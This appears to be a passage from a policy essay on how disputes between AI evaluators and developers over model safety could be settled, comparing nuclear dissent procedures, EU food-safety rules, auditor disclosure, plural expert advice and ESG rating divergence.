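| Whole process, from submission to decision | 135 |
| Appeal | a further 77 |

The agreed summary of issues is the part most worth copying for AI. It keeps a panel from answering an easier question than the one the dissenter asked, which is a danger when the dispute is about something hard to pin down, such as whether a test measures the right ability.

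The procedure's weak point is the choice of who decides. *NRC's Decision Making*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes a case in which a reactor had lost one of its emergency diesel generators. Its licence allowed it to run that way for 10 days, and the owner asked for 21 days, then 62. NRC staff formally opposed the agency's approval. The director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which handles such licence requests, had the final decision on their objection. The dissenters could nominate only one member of a three-person panel, and the director could have overruled the panel.

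The record is mixed. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, of which 24 had led to decisions and one had been withdrawn by its author. It surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, eight thought the panel was knowledgeable and impartial, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. These are good results, but the survey excluded everyone who had left the agency, who may include those with the worst experiences. The figures also don't show how often a dissenter changed the outcome.

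Many employees were wary of using the procedure. In an agency-wide survey, 15 percent said they would be unwilling to use it, 18 percent worried that it could harm their careers, and 46 percent were unsure whether it could. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, reported that only 64 percent of staff in a 2015 survey believed they could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. He also found that every respondent to a 2016 survey of dissenters felt they had suffered for dissenting, though he acknowledged that there may have been only one respondent.

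Harrison's review for the NRC, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (2018), collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. The agency's tracking data confirmed the concerns about slowness but could not be used to test the others. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC should keep the procedures even if they never changed a single decision, because staff deserve a formal hearing. That is a reasonable view for an employer, but a procedure that never changed a decision would not make the public safer unless somebody outside the agency used the objections. Lawmakers questioning the NRC's rewriting of its regulations, for example, asked for its staff's non-concurrences in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September.

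### A duty to explain the disagreement

European food law deals with disputes between agencies, where no manager has authority over both sides. Article 30 of the EU's general food law of 2002 requires the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to watch for potential conflicts between its scientific opinions and those of similar bodies. When it finds one, it must contact the other body and make sure they share all relevant information. If the other body is an EU or national agency and a substantive conflict remains, the two must either resolve it or publish a joint document that explains the contested issues and the uncertainties in the data.

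EFSA had to use this procedure in 2023 for bisphenol A, a chemical in plastic containers and the linings of food cans. That April, it cut the amount that people can safely consume each day from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. It relied on studies in which the chemical increased the number of one type of immune cell in mice. The European Medicines Agency objected that nobody had shown that this change leads to disease. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment used other methods and arrived at 200 nanograms, a thousand times EFSA's figure.

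The agencies did not resolve their differences. EFSA published a joint document with each of its critics, and in December 2024 the European Commission banned bisphenol A from most materials that touch food. Article 30 left the decision to politicians but gave them a clear account of the dispute, which showed that much of it was about whether a change in immune cells should count as harm.

A similar duty would have suited METR and Anthropic. They would have had to write a joint document giving both baselines for the acceleration and explaining why they chose different ones. Anthropic would have kept control over its releases, so it is hard to see why a developer confident in its evidence would refuse.

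Some apparent conflicts disappear once the two sides have to explain them. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classed the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to people. IARC looks at whether a substance can cause cancer under some circumstances, even if the risk at ordinary exposures is very small. It considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate, and used only publicly available studies. EFSA assessed the pure substance, as the EU approval process requires, and also had unpublished studies from manufacturers.

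The two bodies had therefore answered partly different questions, and a court that declared one of them right would have misled the public. They did disagree about what some of the same animal studies showed. Article 30 could not require them to produce a joint document, because IARC is neither an EU agency nor a national one.

AI evaluators can easily disagree because they have tested different things. One may test a model with its safeguards switched off to find out what someone who stole it could do, while another tests the product that customers use. If the first calls the model dangerous and the second calls it safe, both may be right. An adjudicator's first job is to find out whether the parties have assessed the same thing.

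### When a financial auditor leaves

US securities law gives outside auditors modest protection when their relationship with a company breaks down. If a listed company dismisses its auditor, or the auditor resigns, the company must announce the departure within four business days. It must also disclose any serious disagreement with the auditor about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit from the previous two financial years or since then. A disagreement counts as serious if the auditor would have mentioned it in its report had it not been resolved to the auditor's satisfaction. The company must report these disagreements even if they were later resolved.

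The company must then show its statement to the departing auditor and ask for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with it. The letter also becomes public, so investors can compare the auditor's account with the company's.

In October 2024 the server maker Super Micro Computer announced that its auditor, Ernst & Young, had resigned because the firm could no longer rely on what the company's management and audit committee told it. The shares fell by about a third in a day. A special committee of the board later reported finding no evidence of misconduct by management, and a new auditor signed off on the accounts in February 2025. Nobody with authority ruled on whether Ernst & Young had been right to resign. The disclosure quickly put pressure on the company, but investors could not learn from it how much of that pressure was deserved.

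A rule like this would suit contracted AI evaluators. A developer that stopped working with an evaluator after a critical review would have to report the disagreement, and the evaluator could correct the developer's account. Currently, an outsider who sees a new evaluator's name in a system card can't tell whether the previous one was too busy or was dropped for being critical.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent developers from shopping for favourable auditors. They would also let a developer correct an auditor's factual errors, but not influence the auditor's conclusions. A non-profit body with government backing, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed US companies, would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. This body could punish an auditor for careless work, but it would not necessarily rule on whether a particular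 AI model is safe, so someone would still need the authority to decide that.

### Reporting dissent about an AI model

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and one of them covers disagreement. At a minimum, the developer must state whether any notable uncertainty or disagreement arose over how to interpret the results. For full credit, it must also summarise the disagreement and explain how it dealt with it, for example by asking independent experts or informing senior leaders before release. If there was none, it must describe how it would have handled one.

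Requiring developers to report when there was no disagreement is clever, because a developer that could otherwise just leave dissent out of a report would have to lie to hide it.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with an invented company. Three of the eight members of its safety team object to the verdict that a model poses "Medium Risk". One worries about what testers observed in an experiment and wants the higher rating of "Elevated Concern" as a precaution. Another thinks the testers didn't imitate well-resourced attackers and asks for four to six more weeks of testing before release. The third expects the model to improve quickly after release and wants the company to plan for the model to cross the threshold within three months.

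The company sends the dispute to three outside experts. After three days, they vote two to one to support the Medium rating but describe the minority's concerns as technically sound. The chief safety officer and the chief executive discuss the case for two days and keep the rating. They also decide to reassess the model sooner, monitor certain kinds of queries more closely and consult biosecurity experts. The company sends all the positions to the UK and US government institutes, which recommend nearly the same course.

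This invented example shows what a good report would contain, but it is not evidence that the procedure works or that any company follows it. The ending is also very convenient because the government institutes agree with the leadership, so the example doesn't show what would happen if they disagreed.

Even in this ideal case, the panel voted on only part of the dispute. The three dissenters wanted different things, and only one wanted a higher rating. Another wanted more weeks of testing, which the vote for "Medium" did not address and the company never granted. The NRC agrees on a summary of the issues with the dissenter, and doing so here would have caught the omission. The review was also short. Three people worked for three days, about a ninth of the person-days that Barrett and colleagues spent on a single safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

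STREAM grades how well a developer reports its evaluations, not the quality of the tests or the soundness of the verdict. A company could overrule every dissenter, describe this accurately and get full marks. However, an executive who has to publish the dissent may think harder before dismissing it.

Real reports have contained parts of what STREAM recommends. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, whose weights anyone could download, the model card listed outside reviewers' recommendations about OpenAI's testing methods, including some that OpenAI had not adopted and its reasons. The disagreement it disclosed was about methods, and OpenAI judged the recommendations itself. When five employees gave worrying answers in Anthropic's February 2026 survey, Anthropic questioned them further, whereas the invented company would have sent the dispute to an outside panel.

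### Who has the last word now

A developer's own leaders usually make the final decision. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the process. Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy before its 2026 rewrite, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. An outside evaluator that disagrees can advise the developer and, if its contract allows, publish its findings, but it can't stop a release.

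The EU has gone furthest in giving someone other than the developer the authority to decide. Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

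A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office. The panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, but the office decides whether to act on it. The Act has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator would have to persuade the panel or the office to take up the matter, and the dispute would then be between the regulator and the company.

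US proposals mostly address other problems. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped protect developers from some lawsuits. A certifying body could have refused a certificate, which would have given its judgement some weight, but the developer could still have released the model without one. AB 1405, a 2025 California bill, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but it would not help an auditor whose findings a developer had ignored.

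Annual audits, like those lawmakers in Illinois and New York have considered, would add a second opinion on each developer. But the developer could ignore that opinion unless the law also specifies what happens after a bad audit.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would forbid companies to deploy advanced AI systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. This would be a strong power to compel testing, but release would depend on taking part, and a developer could do so, get a worrying result and dispute what it meant.

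Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, so an auditor could not use it to block a release if the company overruled them.

### Capture and expertise

A decider is only useful if it judges independently, but the companies it regulates will try to influence it, and the government may too. Congress created the NRC to keep the regulation of nuclear power separate from its promotion, which became the job of the Department of Energy. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that officials from that department now sit on a board steering the NRC's reform under an executive order. The UK and US institutes that test AI models have been in a similar position from the start,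 because they belong to government departments that also promote their countries' technology industries.

A captured decider can be worse than none. Defenders of adjudication can reply that it approves whatever the developer wants, and developers already release what they want. This is right about the release itself, but official approval also reassures people. Customers, journalists and legislators may stop asking questions about a model once a government body has cleared it, and a critic who disagreed only with a company now disagrees with the state too.

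Published reasons are the best protection, because they let outsiders check whether a ruling follows from the evidence. The NRC publishes summaries of its decisions on differing professional opinions and releases key records if the dissenter asks. At the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Harrison, a manager who decides against the recommendation in such a dispute must write a memo explaining why. Redactions would weaken this safeguard in AI, since a ruling that relies on secret data is hard to check.

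An honest decider may still lack the knowledge to judge well. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared auditing in nine industries and estimated that a public body for advanced AI might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US. Governments can lose such people quickly. Bradley Crowell, a commissioner at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Many of those who left were senior specialists. AI companies pay very well, so an AI regulator would probably find it at least as hard to keep its experts.

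Whoever has the authority to decide doesn't have to do the whole audit. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the methods, collecting the evidence and judging it, and different bodies can do each part. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, companies' own staff help to collect the evidence, but public bodies judge it. Across the nine industries, public bodies tended to take a larger part where the dangers were greater and the information more sensitive. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether this choice by governments worked better.

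For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, and leave more routine audits to private firms under public supervision. Kantrowitz's judges would have needed even less expertise, because the advocates on each side would have explained the evidence and attacked each other's mistakes. This works only if both advocates have seen the same evidence, since METR, for example, can't expose a flaw in data that Anthropic hasn't shown it.

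### How long a ruling can take

AI developers release models quickly, and existing procedures for settling disputes are slow. The NRC's goal of 135 business days (27 weeks) is nearly seven times the 20 business days that evaluators say an independent evaluation often needs. An appeal would bring the total to about 42 weeks. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, so if someone had objected to the February report, a process on the NRC's timetable might have produced a decision around the time the next report appeared.

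The NRC has found its own procedures too slow. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that staff use them about ten times a year or less, and that an NRC official said many of the issues staff raise are not very important for safety. In March 2026 the agency revised the process to shorten it, which Nuclear News describes as part of a wider effort to license reactors faster. Formal legal hearings take even longer. *Navigating Nuclear* (National Law Review) reports that new NRC rules meant to speed up contested licensing cases still set schedules of 12 or 18 months for the more complex ones.

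A delay can be worthwhile, though, even for someone fairly tolerant of risk. The more tolerant of the two assessors in the first section put the probability that the model was unsafe at 3 percent, and his expected loss from releasing it at once was 0.27*D*, where *D* is the loss from withholding a safe model.

Suppose instead that a review lasting *t* weeks would reveal for certain whether the model is safe, and that withholding a safe model for good costs as much as delaying it by a year. The delay is a loss only if the model turns out to be safe, so its expected cost is

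0.97 × (*t*/52) × *D*.

For the tolerant assessor, a four-week review means a loss of about 0.07*D*, much less than the 0.27*D* from immediate release. He should accept any review shorter than about 14 weeks. The cautious assessor, who would otherwise refuse to release the model at all, should also welcome a four-week review, because it might allow a safe model to be released. The two can therefore agree to wait for a ruling even though they disagree about whether to release the model today. But a review as long as the NRC's 27 weeks would mean a loss of 0.50*D*, and the tolerant assessor would rather release the model immediately.

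No real review is certain to find the truth, so the longest delay worth accepting is shorter than this. The calculation still suggests that an AI adjudicator should have a deadline of weeks. It would also need the power to set interim terms, such as letting the developer supply the model to a few vetted customers until it rules. Without that power, a developer could release the model during the review and make the ruling pointless.

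### When the decider is wrong

If a single authority issues a wrong ruling that every developer must follow, they all make the same mistake, and no competitor or rival regulator has taken a different course that might reveal it. How much this matters depends on the type of mistake.

Suppose five companies each have an equally dangerous model, and a reviewer misses the danger 10 percent of the time. If each company has its own reviewer and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the five models is approved is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If one reviewer makes a single decision for all five, the chance is 10 percent. If a single release would be enough to cause a disaster, one reviewer is much safer than five. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic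 member is likely to act even if the rest judge correctly that nobody should.

The result reverses if the five models are harmless and useful and each reviewer blocks a harmless model 10 percent of the time. Five independent reviewers would block all five models only one time in 100,000, while a single reviewer would block all five one time in ten. Reviewers who share methods and read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes, so the real differences would be smaller in both cases.

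Central authority is easiest to justify for harms that one bad release could cause and nobody could undo, such as help with a biological weapon. It is harder to justify for questions such as how much a chatbot should refuse to answer, where a mistake does limited damage and people can compare companies' different approaches to see which works better.

Even for the gravest risks, there needs to be a way to reopen a ruling when the facts change. The NRC won't reconsider an issue it has already settled through the procedure unless there is significant new information. That rule saves a slow-moving agency from hearing the same complaint repeatedly. AI models change so often that there is usually new information. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's findings should lapse automatically once its key assumptions no longer hold. If rulings lapsed in the same way, a developer that wanted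 to keep selling a model after a major update would have to show that the old ruling still applied.

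## Keeping several assessments and publishing the dissent

When one authority rules for everyone, nobody publishes a rival assessment that might expose its mistakes. Pluralists would have several assessors work from different methods or values, and would publish every assessment, including any dissent from the adopted verdict. Someone would still decide about the release, but would know where the assessors disagreed.

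The philosopher Helen Longino made an influential case for criticism from different standpoints in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). She argued that evidence supports a conclusion only together with background assumptions, and that people rarely notice the assumptions everyone around them shares. Someone with a different standpoint is more likely to notice them. Longino therefore held that a community is more objective the better it exposes its assumptions to criticism. She set four conditions. The community must have recognised places for criticism. It must respond to criticism and change its beliefs when it has no answer. Both sides must share some standards for judging whether an objection is relevant. Qualified people must have equal intellectual authority, so that no view wins because of its holder's power.

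METR's first review of Anthropic fits this account well. METR objected that a speed-up could be dangerous before full automation. This challenged an assumption built into Anthropic's survey question, so surveying more of the staff would not have revealed the problem. The later dispute did not meet Longino's fourth condition, because Anthropic decided which of METR's evidence readers could see.

### Plural and conditional advice

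Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, made a practical proposal for expert committees in his 2010 *Nature* article *Keep it complex*. He starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. He adds ambiguity, where experts disagree about which options, harms or benefits to consider, and ignorance, where nobody knows what they have overlooked. A single probability suits only risk, but committees usually negotiate one interpretation whichever of the four they face.

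Stirling wants advice to be plural and conditional, meaning that it sets out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence and states the questions, assumptions, values or interests behind each one. His main evidence is a set of 63 studies on the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Their results differed by several orders of magnitude, and together they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Yet many gave a tiny range of uncertainty or none at all, so a minister who read only one of these could easily have thought the matter settled.

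Suppose an AI company wants to release a model that is good at breaking into computer networks, with safeguards against misuse. Some assessors think real networks are much harder to break into than the practice ones in the tests, and put the chance that the unprotected model could enable a serious attack at 20 percent. Others put it at 80 percent. The developer thinks its safeguards have a 3 percent chance of failing if the model is that capable, while outside testers say 30 percent. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the risk. The last two columns apply the limits of the cautious and the tolerant assessor from the first section.

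| Are real networks much harder than the tests? | Are the safeguards as strong as the developer thinks? | Risk | With a 1% limit | With a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.6% | Release | Release |
| No | Yes | 2.4% | Withhold | Release |
| Yes | No | 6% | Withhold | Release |
| No | No | 24% | Withhold | Withhold |

The mean of the four risks is 8.25 percent. A panel that reported only this figure would lead someone with a 10 percent limit to release the model, without telling her that one combination of assumptions makes the risk nearly three times as high. The table also shows which research would help. She needs only one of the two favourable assumptions to be true if her limit is 10 percent, but both if it is 1 percent. With the 10 percent limit, proof that the safeguards are strong would therefore be enough for her to release the model.

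However, the table does not show how probable each row is. If nearly every competent assessor believes the first row, giving the fourth equal space is misleading. The number of rows also doubles with each disputed assumption, so ten assumptions would produce 1,024 rows. Someone has to choose which assumptions are reasonable and important enough to include, and that choice can be biased.

Plural advice need not prevent a decision. Stirling's example is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, whose members vote on a single interest rate while the Bank publishes their differing recommendations and reasons. He also sat on a 2003 UK review of genetically modified crops, which set out gaps in knowledge and conflicting views and gave "neither a red nor a green light". He thinks supporters and critics worked together better because neither side had to lose. But he reports that the review's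 minutes recorded covert attempts to damage his career, and that its approach had not been repeated by 2010.

These examples show that committees can work this way, but not that they make better decisions by doing so. Stirling also argues that dissenters gave early warnings about damage to the ozone layer and about mad cow disease. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right. Judging how much weight dissent deserves would also require counting the false alarms.

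### When an equally competent auditor disagrees

An auditor who learns of a colleague's dissent must decide whether to change her mind. Philosophers discuss this as disagreement between "epistemic peers", people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

Conciliationists say that she should move towards the other view. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 per person and the other gets $45. They are usually equally reliable, so each should become much less confident. Neither can dismiss the other just for getting a different answer, since the other could do the same.

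Adam Elga, another conciliationist, proposes that you estimate your chance of being right in such a disagreement from what you knew before you thought about the disputed question. Suppose two auditors each reach the correct verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the first is right and the second is wrong is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent, and the reverse is equally likely, so each has a 50 percent chance of being right when they disagree. If the first were right 95 percent of the time and the second 80 percent, the two chances would be 19 and 4 percent. The first would then be right in about 83 percent of their disagreements, and should move less toward the other's verdict than if their records were equal.

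Defenders of steadfast views, such as Thomas Kelly, reply that the evidence may still favour an auditor's original judgement. Suppose the test results support a 20 percent risk. She says 20 percent, but a peer misreads the results and says 80. If both move to 50, they end up with the same belief even though only she reasoned well, and the test results hardly matter any more. Kelly accepts that a peer's opinion is some evidence, but holds that it should not automatically outweigh the rest.

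Kelly's view explains what would justify an auditor in keeping her verdict, but she can't use it to tell whether she made the mistake, because an auditor who has misread the results usually thinks she has read them correctly. Conciliation is therefore the safer guide to how confident she should be. She should recheck her work and, if the dispute could change the decision, ask for more time. If she can point to an error, as METR did with Anthropic's miscounted survey answer, she can hold firm for a reason that a third person can check.

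If two auditors both move their estimates to 50 percent before writing their reports, readers will see two experts who agree, and won't learn that one began at 20 and the other at 80, or why. Each auditor should therefore record her first judgement and her reasons, then say how far the other's opinion changed her mind. A conciliationist, who thinks auditors who disagree should move closer together, can still support publishing their dissent.

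It can also be hard to tell who is a peer. Elga notes that people who disagree about many related questions may have no neutral way to judge each other's competence. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found two broad outlooks among AI experts, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Experts less familiar with AI safety concepts tended to rate the risk of catastrophe lower.

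The correlation is a weak reason for a worried auditor to discount the sceptics, because their doubts about the danger could explain why they have read less about it. A colleague's record at interpreting similar tests is a better guide to his judgement than his general outlook on AI. If redactions have kept him from seeing the same evidence as her, they are not yet peers in the philosophers' sense, and she should try to get him that evidence before weighing their disagreement.

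### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is an attempt to describe what experts agree and disagree on. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Civil society groups and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reviewed a draft. The writers had full discretion over the text and made no policy recommendations. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report, but a disclaimer says that it does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor. The United States did not back the 2026 edition, but the writers could publish without its support.

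The section on loss of control comes close to what Stirling recommends. Some experts think it implausible that AI systems will come to operate outside anyone's control with no easy way to regain it, while others think this likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them, and they examine the evidence on each. In the section on jobs, they explain that economists' forecasts differ partly because economists make different assumptions about whether AI will do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear, and they show which forecast each assumption leads to.

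The 2026 edition focuses more on what views about loss of control depend on than on recording the separate views. Readers can't tell how many contributors hold each view, and can identify who holds it only through the works cited. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), summarised three positions: that loss of control is implausible, that it is likely, and that it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because of its severity. The 2026 summary gives only two and no longer lists "likely" separately. It explains the sources of disagreement better, but someone who read only that summary might not realise that some experts had considered loss of control likely. A count of the contributors holding each view would help, although it would partly reflect whom the organisers had invited.

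### Two ratings of the same companies

Independent assessors publish separate ratings of AI companies' safety practices. In one of these, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

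*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) covers only companies' written policies for managing catastrophic risk. It scores 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Five companies appear in both ratings.

| Company | SaferAI score for the written framework | Index grade for safety frameworks | Index grade overall |
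|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues credited Meta for explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, and marked Google DeepMind down for relying more on discretionary wording. They note that another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. They attribute such differences to what each rating covers. For example, other raters also count safety research and published test results.

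The Index's own grades mostly support this explanation. Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69 grade points overall, but by only one step, about 0.3 points, on safety frameworks. Timing may explain some of the remaining disagreement. SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, for example, while the Index used evidence up to June 2026. But the Index's previous edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, was closer in time to SaferAI's scoring and also put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta overall. A difference of one percentage point in SaferAI's scores also means little, because its scorers had to choose between marks such as 25, 50 and 75 percent.

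The two groups disagree more about how good the best company is. Anthropic's framework gets a B− from one and 34 percent from the other. Much of this gap comes from their different standards. SaferAI's criteria are deliberately aspirational, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 54 percent. A journalist who quoted either result without explaining the standard behind it would mislead readers.

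Neither rating fully publishes the dissent among its assessors. Readers of the Index can't tell whether a C is the average of seven Cs or of four Bs, two Ds and an F. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so outsiders can challenge the scores. But they revised the scores until their disagreements were minimal, so readers can't tell which ones were contested. They did disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in their ranking.

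The assessors also come from a small community. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, graded companies for the Index and was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*. Malcolm Murray co-wrote the SaferAI study and led a chapter of the same report. This overlap is understandable in a field with few experts, but it means that there may be fewer different viewpoints than published assessments.

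### What investors learned from conflicting ratings

Investors have much more experience with conflicting ratings, such as ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies for 2014. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. A company in one agency's top tenth could be rated below average by another.

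To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and labour practices, and averaged each agency's indicators within each category. They then used regression to estimate the weight each agency gave each category, and reproduced the original ratings with 79 to 99 percent accuracy. They split the differences between agencies into three parts. Scope divergence arises when one agency covers something that another ignores, measurement divergence when agencies score the same category differently, and weight divergence when they weight it differently.

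In an invented example, two raters score the same AI developer. The first gives 80 for testing and 50 for governance, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for a total of 68. The second gives 60 for testing and 20 for security, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, for a total of 36. Governance adds 20 points to the first total and security adds 12 to the second, so the difference in scope accounts for 8 points of the 32-point gap. If both raters weighted testing at 0.5, their testing scores would put them 0.5 × (80 − 60) = 10 points apart, which is the part of the gap due to measurement. The remaining 14 points come from the different weights they give testing.

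For the real ratings, measurement (raters scoring the same thing differently) explained 56 percent of the divergence, scope 38 percent and weights only 6 percent. This counts against the pluralist view, because if raters disagreed mainly about what matters, most of the divergence should come from scope and weights.

Some of that is legitimate, since one agency may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. But the agencies' scores were not always highly correlated even for simple facts on the public record. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in the others. This effect explained 15 percent of the variation in category scores. Publishing several such ratings does not show readers which assumptions lead to which verdict. It also gives companies mixed signals about what to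 improve, which may lead them to invest less in improvement.

Some of the same researchers nevertheless oppose forcing the agencies to agree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that a standard rating would lock in an imperfect measure, which companies could manipulate, and would discourage anyone from developing a better one. They also find that the ratings contain useful information despite the disagreement, especially about the relationship with stock returns. Berg (2025), in a later article also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, recommends standardising what companies disclose while leaving raters free to interpret it. He expects the divergence to persist because ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome.

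People can check only some outcomes in AI evaluation. AISI can find out whether a particular jailbreak works, but nobody can check directly whether the probability of a catastrophe was 1 percent. Under Berg's division, which suits AI well, developers would disclose test results and grading rules in a common format, and evaluators would publish separate judgements of what the results imply. Close agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the major credit rating agencies all gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

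### Choosing the kindest assessor

If several assessors are available, a company can look for the most lenient one. Berg and colleagues say ESG ratings don't have this problem, because investors pay for them. Companies pay for their own credit ratings, so they have a motive and an opportunity to shop around. Contracted AI evaluators are in a similar position to credit rating agencies even when, like METR, they take no payment, because the developer chooses who gets access.

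Shopping for a favorable assessment can mislead the public even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a model's true risk is 5 percent, and five assessors make independent errors that are typically about a factor of three in either direction. The lowest of the five estimates will usually be about 1.4 percent. A developer that publishes only that estimate can truthfully call it an independent assessment, although it understates the risk by a factor of about 3.5.

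Pluralists can reply that this tactic works only if the developer can hide the other four assessments. A rule could require it to register each assessment before the work starts and publish every result, as medical researchers register clinical trials. Assessors who use public information, such as Stelling and colleagues, also make it harder to shop for a favorable assessment, because a developer can't stop them by declining to hire them. These are good remedies for selective publication, but they don't stop a developer from choosing five lenient assessors, so someone else should choose at least some of them.

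### Doubt as a product

Companies can also exploit a record of disagreement. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the tobacco industry and others promoted dissenting scientists to make settled questions look open. An AI developer could pay a respectable sceptic to dispute each worrying finding and tell legislators that the experts disagree.

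Whether publishing dissent works depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a developer may release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, doubt helps the developer. If the developer must first show that the model is safe, doubt delays the release, and a competitor, rather than the developer, might pay to create doubt.

Stirling replies that a single official verdict is easier to manipulate than plural advice, because anyone who can influence the committee's wording controls what the decision-maker hears. Plural advice makes such pressure more visible, though he accepts that it can still be manipulated and is not a cure-all. A follower of Longino would add that dissenters have duties too, and that someone who keeps repeating an objection after others have answered it no longer contributes to objectivity.

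Both replies have merit, but Longino's reintroduces an adjudicator, because someone must rule on whether an objection has been answered. A simpler precaution is to make all assessors, including dissenters, disclose who pays them, which assumption drives their verdict, and what result would change their mind. A sincere critic should find it fairly easy to name such a result, while someone whose job is to keep the dispute going has good reason to avoid naming one, and readers would notice the evasion.

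### Does published dissent improve decisions?

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from the Bank of England, whose interest-rate committee publishes its members' votes. In 2004 the economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen found that these votes helped to predict later rate changes. When a minority wanted a higher rate, the committee tended to raise it afterwards. The dissent was therefore informative, but this does not show that publishing it led to better decisions.

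An experiment could test that directly. Researchers would take past AI models for which some answers are now known, such as whether outsiders broke the safeguards within three months, and disguise the models' identities. They would randomly assign officials and company directors to see the same evidence in one of three forms: a single verdict, an average with a range, or a table of assumptions and verdicts with the dissent attached. The participants would state probabilities and decide whether to release each model. The researchers would score those decisions using penalties set beforehand for each type of mistake. Some participants in each group would also see a plausible but misleading objection written to benefit a company.

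Pluralists would have strong support if the table's readers made better decisions than the others and were misled no more by the planted objection. If the table's readers mostly chose whichever row supported what they already wanted to do, the critics would be right.

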